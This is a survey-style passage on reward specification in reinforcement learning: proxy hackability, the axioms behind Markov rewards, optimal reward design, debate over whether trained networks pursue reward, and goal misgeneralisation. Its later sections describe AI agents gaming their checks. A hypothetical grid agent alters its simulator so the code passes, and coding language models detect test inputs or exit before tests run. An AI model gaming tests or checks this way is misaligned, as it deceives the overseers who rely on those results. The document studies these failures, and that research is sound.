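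*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less demanding standard for a safe proxy. It starts with a reference policy and considers only proxies that correlate with the intended objective while the agent follows that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy by the intended objective. For the household robot, the natural reference policy is cleaning. If some hours are dirtier than others, the sensor's reward rises and falls with the owner's benefit while the robot cleans, so the two correlate. But the robot still maximises the proxy by covering the sensor, which benefits the owner less than cleaning does, so the proxy is hackable by this definition too.

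### Rewarding the means

Hitting the targets in Coast Runners was a means of getting the boat round the course, just as capturing pieces is a means of winning in Sutton and Barto's chess example. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for the means can ruin the result.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it gets a large reward M and then returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

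For example, if ε = 1/100 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1, which an agent gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

Now suppose the designer's proxy is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal, perhaps to encourage progress.

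| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at the instrumental goal. The proxy gives 20 times as much reward for the terminal goal, but the agent can reach that goal only about once every 102 steps, while it can collect the reward of 5 at every step. In this example, any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal has the same effect.

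Marklund and colleagues describe this error as mixing up reward and value. Value here means the return the best policy would obtain from a state onwards, relative to that policy's average, not the agent's own estimate. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. A proxy that gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 is equivalent to a blend of about 94% reward and 6% value. Their main theorem shows that for any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy gets the worst possible average, −1, if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

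A designer who learns the reward function from people's choices, instead of writing it by hand, can make the same error. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like the taste, or she may dislike it but care about her health. The usual method for learning a reward function assumes that people compare only the rewards in the two options they see. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider what each option is likely to lead to. They prove that in that case the usual method, given unlimited single-step comparisons, learns the value function and treats it as the reward function. In the three-state example, this again produces an average of −1 under mild conditions on M.

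The theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can remain in unrewarding states that lead to them. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose proxy rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. The therapist gets no more reward once the patient is cured, so it may keep assigning short exercises and never move on to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

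Rewarding progress can be safe if the designer does it carefully. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds rewards for progress without changing how policies rank. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studies a teacher who replaces the task's reward function to help the agent learn faster while trying to leave the best policies unchanged. These proxies differ from the original reward on purpose, and the difference does no harm as long as the ranking of policies stays the same.

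### When more capability makes things worse

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a misspecified reward would lead to catastrophe rather than a nuisance like a boat driving in circles. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes but not the actions that lead to them. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

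Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best an agent can do if it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the result when a very capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect this to be far worse, because such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, V†, between the two baselines.

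The main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about r* that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the intended objective and the proxy, in bits. On the right, σ̄ measures how much the true reward varies when a capable agent maximises the unrelated reward function. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are, and it grows as V̄ + σ̄/2 approaches zero. For each outcome, we take the best chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment has of producing that outcome, and average this chance over the possible environments. The number p is the highest of these averages.

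The factor 1/p is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must list, since any single outcome may turn out to be impossible in the agent's environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any designer could supply.

The total is so large because of those estimates, not the theorem. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. For D to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be less than 2^(−10^12).

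The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning how bad one blackout is would give no information about how bad another is. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same reward, but still treat the groups as independent. They argue that grouping helps little, assuming that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. If a capable agent could reach at least one outcome in some group in almost every environment, p would be close to 1 and the list of alternatives would hardly be needed. How much the theorem implies about real systems therefore depends largely on how well a reward function generalises from the cases its designer considered.

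A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents that optimise less, with a penalty for moving away from the uninformed policies that achieve V₀. If some of these policies are better than others, then for any nonzero amount of information, some proxy and degree of optimisation together do better than V₀. A poor proxy that would be disastrous for a strong agent can thus still be useful to a weak one.

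### The case for trial and error

One objection is that designers don't have to get the reward right in advance. Anyone who saw the boat going in circles could change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this trial and error to a contract that both parties expect to renegotiate. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also includes a proof that, under its assumptions, a repaired proxy is no longer hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

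But a designer can fix only the failures she can see, and a fix helps only if the damage is reversible. She may not be able to detect a failure from the proxy itself. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy return and the true return rose together at first, but then the true return suddenly collapsed while the proxy return kept rising, so a designer who looked only at the proxy would have thought that training was still improving.

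Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, so there are fewer shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes, much as coding agents have reportedly altered the tests that score them. Both of the operator's measures improve, and the first visible sign of trouble may be a catastrophic blackout, so the operator could correct the reward function only after the damage had occurred.

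Repairs to the reward may also fail to keep up with the agent. If the company behind the AI therapist stopped it from repeating one short exercise, the therapist might settle on another intermediate step. Laidlaw and colleagues point to recommender systems, where hand-designed rewards have harmed users' experience despite extensive engineering. A strongly strategic agent might also resist the repair. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers might have to "buy out" such an agent, as one party to a contract pays the other to accept new terms.

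Another approach is to let the agent keep learning what the designer wants as it acts. Van Roy points out that the genie could have saved Midas by asking whether he was sure and whether he meant food too. Marklund and colleagues also favour continual updating, though their theorem assumes a fixed proxy and so doesn't cover it. This approach works only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain and can ask someone who knows the answer before it does anything irreversible.

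### Whose objective?

So far r* has belonged to a single designer, but a reward function for a real product has to serve more people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count the designer, the user and anyone else the agent's behaviour affects as "relevant humans". A social media company may want its news feed to keep people on the site, while users want to be informed and get on with their day. A feed that holds their attention for hours achieves the company's objective, but it counts as reward hacking if r* represents what the users want.

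Even one organisation may not have a consistent objective. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system that looks foolish can be a sensible way to do so. If they are right, an outsider can't infer that somebody has made a mistake just because an organisation rewards one thing and hopes for another.

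With several people, there may be no r* to approximate. Suppose three housemates share the cleaning robot and vote on whether it should clean by day, clean by night or stay off. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

- Ana: day, night, off
- Ben: night, off, day
- Chloe: off, day, night

Ana and Chloe prefer day to night, Ana and Ben prefer night to off, and Ben and Chloe prefer off to day, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. No reward function can reproduce them, because it would have to give day a higher return than night, night a higher return than off, and off a higher return than day. In their account of objective goals, Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a designer with one set of preferences over everything she might observe.

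The housemates could still choose a reward function, for example by adding up points for each option, but they would first have to agree on how many points each person's wishes deserve. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to make the same point about whole societies, arguing that a coherent measure of social welfare requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people will inevitably disagree with the result. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) likewise identifies reward design as a problem when people don't agree on what counts as good behaviour. An agent that perfectly maximised the reward function the housemates chose would still act against the wishes of at least one of them.

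## Separating the designer's preferences from the agent's reward

The three housemates had no shared ranking for a reward function to reproduce. A single owner usually has one, so we can start from her ranking and ask when some reward function matches it. Bowling and colleagues do this in their analysis of the reward hypothesis. They define a goal by someone's preferences, without mentioning reward, so that what a person wants stays separate from the number an agent receives.

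### Preferences over histories

A history is the sequence of everything an agent observes and does over some finite number of steps. Chance affects which history occurs, so the preferences must cover lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The preferences don't refer to any particular environment. The environment only determines which histories are possible and how likely each one is under a given policy. One policy is at least as good as another if, for every history length beyond some point, it produces a lottery that is at least as good.

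Bowling and colleagues then adopt four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. For the owner of a cleaning robot, the axioms require the following:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. She never finds them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. The housemates' majority vote breaks this rule.
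- Independence: if she prefers a clean kitchen to a clean bedroom, she also prefers a coin toss for a clean kitchen or nothing to a coin toss for a clean bedroom or nothing.
- Continuity: if she ranks a clean kitchen above a clean bedroom, and a clean bedroom above nothing, then some gamble between the kitchen and nothing is exactly as good to her as the bedroom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function, u, whose expected value ranks lotteries in the same order. This function already provides a reward, since each step can be rewarded by the amount it raises the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the whole history. If the owner values only the first mopping of the day, the reward for mopping depends on whether the robot has already mopped that day. A reward that depends only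 on the latest observation and action, known as a Markov reward, needs one more axiom.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues call their new axiom temporal γ-indifference. It concerns two possible futures, A and B, that follow the same step. Let t be the step, an observation and an action, and let t·A be that step followed by A. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

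The shared step can shrink the gap between the two futures by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1, but can't reverse their order. Preferences have no units, so Bowling and colleagues express the same condition through gambles. With ∼ for indifference and γ short for γ(t), it reads

1/(1 + γ) (t·A) + γ/(1 + γ) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ) (t·B) + γ/(1 + γ) A

Suppose t is an hour of recharging, A is a clean house, B is a dirty house and γ is 0.9. One gamble gives a 10/19 chance of recharging and then a clean house, and a 9/19 chance of a dirty house at once. The other gives a 10/19 chance of recharging and then a dirty house, and a 9/19 chance of a clean house at once. The owner has to be indifferent between them. The first gives a slightly better chance of a clean house, but the delay exactly cancels that advantage. If γ were 1, each chance would be 1/2, and she wouldn't care whether recharging delayed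 the clean house or the dirty one.

The main theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where the empty history has a utility of 0 and u ranks lotteries as the preferences do. Part of the proof is short. If B is the empty history, then u(B) is 0 and t·B is simply t, so the condition on gaps becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). Naming u(t) the reward r(t) gives the equation in the theorem. Applying that equation again and again, with the same γ each time, produces r(t₁) + γr(t₂) + γ²r(t₃) and so on, which is the discounted return.

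The theorem derives both the reward and the discount from the preferences. The discount factor determined whether covering the sensor had a higher return than cleaning, so a designer who picks one for convenience also chooses part of the goal, perhaps without noticing. The discount can also vary from step to step. For example, if it is 0 at the end of a game, nothing in the next game affects the value of this one.

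### Goals that break an axiom

The theorem shifts the argument over the reward hypothesis to whether someone could reasonably have a goal that breaks one of the axioms.

Abel and colleagues question the completeness axiom. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may be similarly incomparable. A robot's owner might care about both a tidy house and her family's privacy without having a rate at which she would trade one for the other, but a reward function sets one anyway. Researchers can instead give an agent several rewards, which can express more goals than a single number. Bowling and colleagues accept this, but point out that the additional goals all break at least one axiom.

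Independence fails when a designer puts a limit on an average. Suppose the owner wants as many clean rooms as possible, provided the robot uses no more than 2 units of power a day on average. Plan A cleans one room with 1 unit, and plan B cleans three rooms with 3 units. She prefers A because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose she tosses a coin each morning and runs the robot only if the coin lands heads. Average power use falls to 0.5 units under A and 1.5 under B. Both are now within the limit and B cleans more rooms, so she prefers B. Engineers often use rules like hers, but no single reward function can reproduce her ranking of these lotteries.

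Attitudes to risk can also violate independence. Abel and colleagues cite the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a certain prize over a gamble with a higher average, but take the riskier option once both prizes become unlikely. These choices may be irrational, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them, so irrational behaviour alone doesn't refute the hypothesis. However, a cautious owner's choices may reflect what she wants, and a reward function that rates gambles only by their average return will then misrepresent her preferences.

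Abel and a different group of co-authors had already found other limits in 2021, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Bowling and colleagues trace one of that paper's counterexamples to the fifth axiom. In a version with the cleaning robot, the robot alternates between the kitchen and the hall and can use a red or a blue mop in each. The owner wants it to use different mops in the two rooms to avoid spreading germs, but she doesn't mind which mop goes where. If reward depends only on the room and the mop, the return is the sum of a kitchen part and a hall part. The returns of the two policies she likes, red–blue and blue–red, add up to a total that includes each mop once in each room. The two policies she dislikes, red–red and blue–blue, have the same total. The two good policies therefore can't both have higher returns than both bad ones. The designer can solve this by making the state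 record which mop the robot used last, as Abel and others do in later work.

Another of the 2021 counterexamples concerns a designer who cares how a machine would behave in an emergency that never occurs in its environment. Suppose the owner prefers a robot that would stop for a child, but no child ever enters the house. A robot that would stop and one that wouldn't produce the same histories, so they earn the same return, and no reward in that environment can express her preference. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assumption, since they compare policies only through the histories that result. If there is even a small chance that a child will enter, the histories can differ, and a reward function can favour the robot that stops.

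### When the owner sees more than the robot

The theorem applies to both subjective goals, held by the agent, and objective goals, held by a designer. A subjective goal ranks histories of the agent's observations and actions, while an objective goal ranks histories of the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never observes. The designer applies the discount herself before sending the agent its reward. The five axioms are the same in both cases, so whether a reward function exists depends on how the preferences are structured and doesn't show whose they are.

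The choice of whose observations to count can matter a lot, as a variant of the cleaning robot example shows. In the original example, fitting the cover was one of the robot's own actions, so it appeared in the robot's history, and the owner could have subtracted reward for it. Suppose instead that a sock sometimes falls from a radiator and blocks the sensor overnight. The robot neither causes this nor observes it. Each hour it receives only a sensor reading and then either cleans or rests.

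On each of two mornings, the sensor registers no dirt for three hours and the robot rests. On the first, professional cleaners have left the floor spotless. On the second, the floor is filthy but the sock covers the sensor. The owner values an hour with a clean floor at 1 and an hour with a dirty floor at 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first morning is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to her, and the second is worth 0.

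| | First morning | Second morning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | no dirt, no dirt, no dirt | no dirt, no dirt, no dirt |
| Robot's actions | rest, rest, rest | rest, rest, rest |
| Worth to the owner | 2.71 | 0 |

Any reward computed from the robot's observations and actions, even from its whole history of them, will be the same on both mornings because the inputs are the same. No subjective goal can therefore rank these mornings as the owner does, but an objective goal can. If she has a camera in the ceiling, she can send the robot a reward of 1 an hour on the first morning and 0 on the second. The reward then also gives the robot information that its sensor can't provide.

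Without a camera, the owner can still choose a useful reward. Suppose that when the sensor registers no dirt, the floor is clean 80% of the time and the sock is there the other 20%. If the robot rests, an hour is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 to her on average. If it cleans, the noise reduces the value of an hour with a clean floor to 0.9, but an hour when the sock is there is worth 0.6, for an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. She should therefore give slightly more reward for cleaning than for resting when the sensor registers no dirt.

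That reward doesn't match her preferences in every case. When the floor is spotless, she would rather the robot rested, but it now earns more by cleaning. The reward is useful to her because it compensates for what this particular robot can't see.

### The optimal reward problem

A designer can look for such rewards systematically. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole history and is separate from the reward that the agent learns from. To test a candidate reward function, they let an agent learn with it in many different environments and average the fitness of the results. The best candidate is

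r_opt = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when the agent learns with reward function r. The search for this function is the optimal reward problem. The agent tries to maximise r throughout its life and need not know that F exists.

This framework helps with the squirrel, whose task was hard to identify. Singh and colleagues put evolution in the designer's place. The squirrel's fitness is then its reproductive success, and eating nuts is rewarding because it usually helped the squirrel's ancestors reproduce. Evolution has no preferences, so fitness here is only a score, but the mathematics is the same as when an engineer supplies the score.

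In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for each step on which it isn't hungry. Thirst doesn't affect fitness directly, but a thirsty animal can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone also penalised thirst. An animal rewarded too much for not being thirsty kept drinking and didn't eat enough.

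An animal could in principle learn the value of water from a reward for eating, since water leads to food. The penalty saves it from having to discover this. The location of water differs between environments, so each animal still learns that during its life and stores it in its value function.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe a further experiment in which the benefit comes much later. An animal lives for 20,000 steps, and boxes contain food only in the second half. The best reward function makes opening a box less unpleasant than other hungry moments, so the animal spends the first half opening empty boxes. When food appears, the animal already knows to open the boxes. An observer might call the earlier behavior play, since the animal gains no fitness during the first 10,000 steps.

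### One reward function with two jobs

Reinforcement learning usually uses one reward function both to judge the agent and to guide its learning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, say this confounds the designer's goals with the agent's. A reward function can describe the designer's preferences, but it can also be a setting of the agent, like the number of steps it plans ahead. The function that best describes those preferences is not necessarily the best setting.

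They demonstrate this with a simulated bird on a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can't see a worm until reaching it, and it plans as if its current observation contained everything relevant about the past. It therefore has no record of which corridors it has just checked, and Singh and colleagues explain that it comes to expect food wherever it has eaten before.

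Sorg and colleagues first gave the bird the designer's own reward of 1 for each worm. They then searched for a better reward, adding a bonus for actions the bird hadn't recently taken from its current position. They averaged the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms per run (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird with the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
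| Bird that moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Bird with the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Bird that tracks where the worm could be, with the designer's own reward | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird usually got stuck and ate about two worms in an entire run, far fewer than it would have eaten by moving at random. The best reward put a weight of only 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on doing something unfamiliar. With this reward and the same limited memory, the bird kept checking the corridors and ate about 12 times as many worms as a bird moving at random. The designer therefore got more of what she wanted from a bird that mostly pursued novelty than from one that shared her goal exactly.

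Here the reward deliberately differs from the designer's objective, and the difference changes which behaviour is best by the agent's reward. The previous section treated such a difference as a mistake, or at best a harmless way to speed up learning. Singh and colleagues point out that this bird's best plan under the designer's reward still leaves it stuck, so a useful reward has to change the plan permanently. Ng, Harada and Russell's method wouldn't be enough, because it keeps the same best policies.

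According to Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sutton had already used the idea in 1990, when he designed a reward to keep an agent exploring a changing environment because the agent otherwise assumed that its environment would stay the same. Sorg notes that designers also often separate their own preferences from the agent's reward by training agents to maximise discounted reward and then judging them by the undiscounted total.

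The best reward function can change while the designer's preferences stay the same. In another of Sorg's experiments, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid as bait. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward function led the agent to live almost entirely on worms, since learning to fish took too long. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best one led it to live almost entirely on fish.

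### What the designer has to know

If a search includes the designer's own reward function, the best candidate will by definition serve her at least as well as her own. But this guarantee depends on her scoring the results correctly. Sorg and colleagues could do this by counting worms. An owner who judges each candidate by the dirt sensor would pick whichever produced the best readings, and the search could lead her back to a robot that covers its sensor. Sorg acknowledges that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. For instance, someone building a self-driving car may forget to penalise driving on the hard shoulder. His thesis sets this problem aside by assuming that the designer knows what she wants.

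The search can also require a lot of computation. Results like the bird experiment show that better reward functions exist. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this "weak mitigation" of an agent's limited computing resources. Most of the early experiments found these functions by testing huge numbers of candidates on tiny grids, with features the researchers chose because they expected them to help.

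Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replace this search with a method that works during a single agent's life. The agent plans with its current reward function. After each step it also receives the designer's reward, and the program adjusts the weights in the agent's reward function in the direction that seems likely to increase the designer's reward. This makes it harder to say what the agent's own goal is, because the planning part of the program maximises one function while the program as a whole keeps changing that function to obtain more of another. On the agent-centric reading, either function could count as the agent's own reward, depending on where we draw the agent's boundary.

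The benefit of a separate reward also depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, the bird moved at random and its reward made no difference. With a few steps of planning, a reward different from the designer's helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, no reward did better than the designer's own. They conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a separate reward.

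A reward tuned to an agent's weaknesses may therefore work against the designer's goal when the agent improves. In the first bird experiment, the bonus for an action is 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action from the same position. An action last taken ten steps ago earns about 0.89, and one taken two steps ago earns about 0.49. The difference of 0.40 is more than twice the 0.147 the bird gets for eating a worm. This does little harm while the bird can't work out where the worm is. A bird that could track the worm and planned well for the same reward might pass up the worm to avoid repeating a recent move, and the designer would then have to search for a new reward.

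## Whether trained systems pursue their reward

Sorg's bird pursued the reward its designers chose because its program contained that reward function and planned with it. In most large systems today, developers use reward during training to adjust a neural network, and the finished network picks its actions without consulting a reward function. Training a network this way doesn't settle whether it pursues its reward, though people who hold either reading often talk as though the network does pursue it.

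Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents generally don't pursue their reward. He says many people assume they do, including Sutton and Barto, and admits that he still believed it himself after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

### What reward does to a network

Turner's essay concerns a family of training methods called policy gradients. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ (theta), and each trial changes them by the rule

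θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a)

Here a is the action the agent took, π(a) is the probability the policy gave it, G is the return that followed, and α (alpha) is a small step size. Moving θ in the direction ∇ln π(a) makes that action more likely, and the return determines only how far θ moves.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses at the start of each trial whether to clean, which gives a return of 6, or cover its sensor, which gives a return of 9. Its only parameter is the log-odds of cleaning, and it currently cleans 90% of the time. With a step size of 0.1, one trial of cleaning raises the probability of cleaning to about 90.5%, and one trial of covering lowers it to about 80%. Covering is rare at first, but its effect is so much larger that the robot learns to cover over many trials. If the robot happens only to clean during training, however, every update strengthens cleaning, and the return of 9 has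 no effect. In both cases, the reward is part of the rule for changing the policy but need not be part of the policy itself.

Turner illustrates this with someone who goes out for pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". Few of these are about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the same process would have strengthened that thought. Turner accepts that someone could come to care about reward this way, but he doesn't think it is the usual way.

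Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot pick up the trash. Later the robot works out what the button does. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button itself, since doing so would only make it press the button more often. A robot that cares about trash might even avoid the button, because it could foresee that pressing the button would make it care less about trash.

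Two familiar arguments suggest that training must produce an agent that pursues reward. One relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain learning algorithms reach the best policy for their reward function. Turner objects that real agents don't explore nearly enough for these theorems to apply. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and if the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world to take cocaine.

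The other argument is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, yet it didn't produce animals that care about spreading them. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If the only reward in a maze is at the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek red things and agents that seek reward.

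He does expect agents to develop some weaker interest in reward, as he thinks people do. In a footnote he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This concession is awkward because he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably makes choices of this kind.

### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, doing whatever it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first policy. Trying to complete the task can earn as much only if the reward matches task completion perfectly in practice, which Christiano calls "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on people's ratings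 of its answers. It can almost always score slightly higher by working out which answer the raters will like most.

This is a good argument wherever the proxy is imperfect and the agent can discover the imperfection. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular training run, because training stops before it has found the best policy, and other pressures affect which policy it finds. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same discussion that regularisation, a common technique that discourages some kinds of network, can favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. He thinks an agent may want the completed task, the reward or both after its first few successes. He would soften Turner's claim to say that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

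Byrnes also uses the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug, even though taking it would trigger a large reward in her brain. Someone who has never taken the drug judges the plan to take it by her learned value function, which rates addiction as bad, so she refuses. The temporal-difference error can correct her prediction only after the reward arrives, and by refusing, she prevents that. Some people go further and change the reward itself, for example by taking disulfiram for a drinking problem, which makes alcohol unpleasant.

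The example shows that an agent can learn from reward all its life and still refuse a large reward that it fully understands. It doesn't quite show that the agent refuses a higher *return*, since addiction may bring years of misery. For that, we would have to imagine a drug with no later harms. On the agent-centric reading, someone who refused even this drug would be making the same kind of mistake as the robot that wrongly gives up on sensor covers, though she may see no reason to regret refusing.

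Part of the dispute is about scope. In 2023, Turner added a note saying that his essay covers only policy-gradient methods that work without a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches possible futures for the one with the most reward pursues reward, and Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined that way.

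Language models complicate Turner's argument for another reason, which he said he had not yet analysed. His trash robot has no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen. A language model has already read a great deal about reward, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen such thoughts from the start. He also mentions that varied training might favour them, because thinking about what earns reward helps with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at one doesn't help with the other.

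### What follows if they do, and if they don't

A trained system might pursue its reward, the intended objective, or something else. The two readings judge these cases differently.

| What the system pursues | Agent-centric reading | Designer-centric reading |
|---|---|---|
| Its reward | It wants what the reading takes it to want, and succeeds if its return is high. | It succeeds only where the proxy leads to what the designer wanted. |
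| The intended objective | It falls short wherever another policy would bring a higher return. | It succeeds, even when this costs it reward. |
| Something else | It succeeds only if its aim happens to bring a high return. | It succeeds only if its aim happens to suit the designer. |

Reward defines the agent's task in all three cases, because the task doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, but reward is what the agent wants only in the first. If a system pursues something else, a better reward function may not solve the designer's problem. She could write a reward function that captures exactly what she wants, train the system until it scores perfectly, and still find that it wants something different.

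### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

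They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only during training. They distinguish it from a failure of skill, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function was correct, so a more careful designer would not have changed it. The agent failed on both readings, because it missed the reward and did not collect the coin as the designer wanted.

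The result is a little less clear-cut than it is usually made out to be, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison using an invisible coin, and found that their agent missed the real coin less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

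More varied training largely removed the problem. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022), the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. This agent may be pursuing either the intended objective or reward. We couldn't tell which by rearranging the coins, because the reward always comes with the coin.

### Cheating by language models

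Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on programming problems, where reward typically depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. The code can detect the test inputs and return the expected answers, or it can end the program before any test runs.

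Models that learn such tricks on one task also use them on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models on one kind of problem that allowed cheating, then gave them harder problems from the programming site LeetCode. One model cheated in 14% of its solutions that passed the visible tests, and two others cheated in 10% of theirs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in good character, based on written rules or values, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on hackable coding tasks. The character training did not prevent the model from learning to cheat on new problems.

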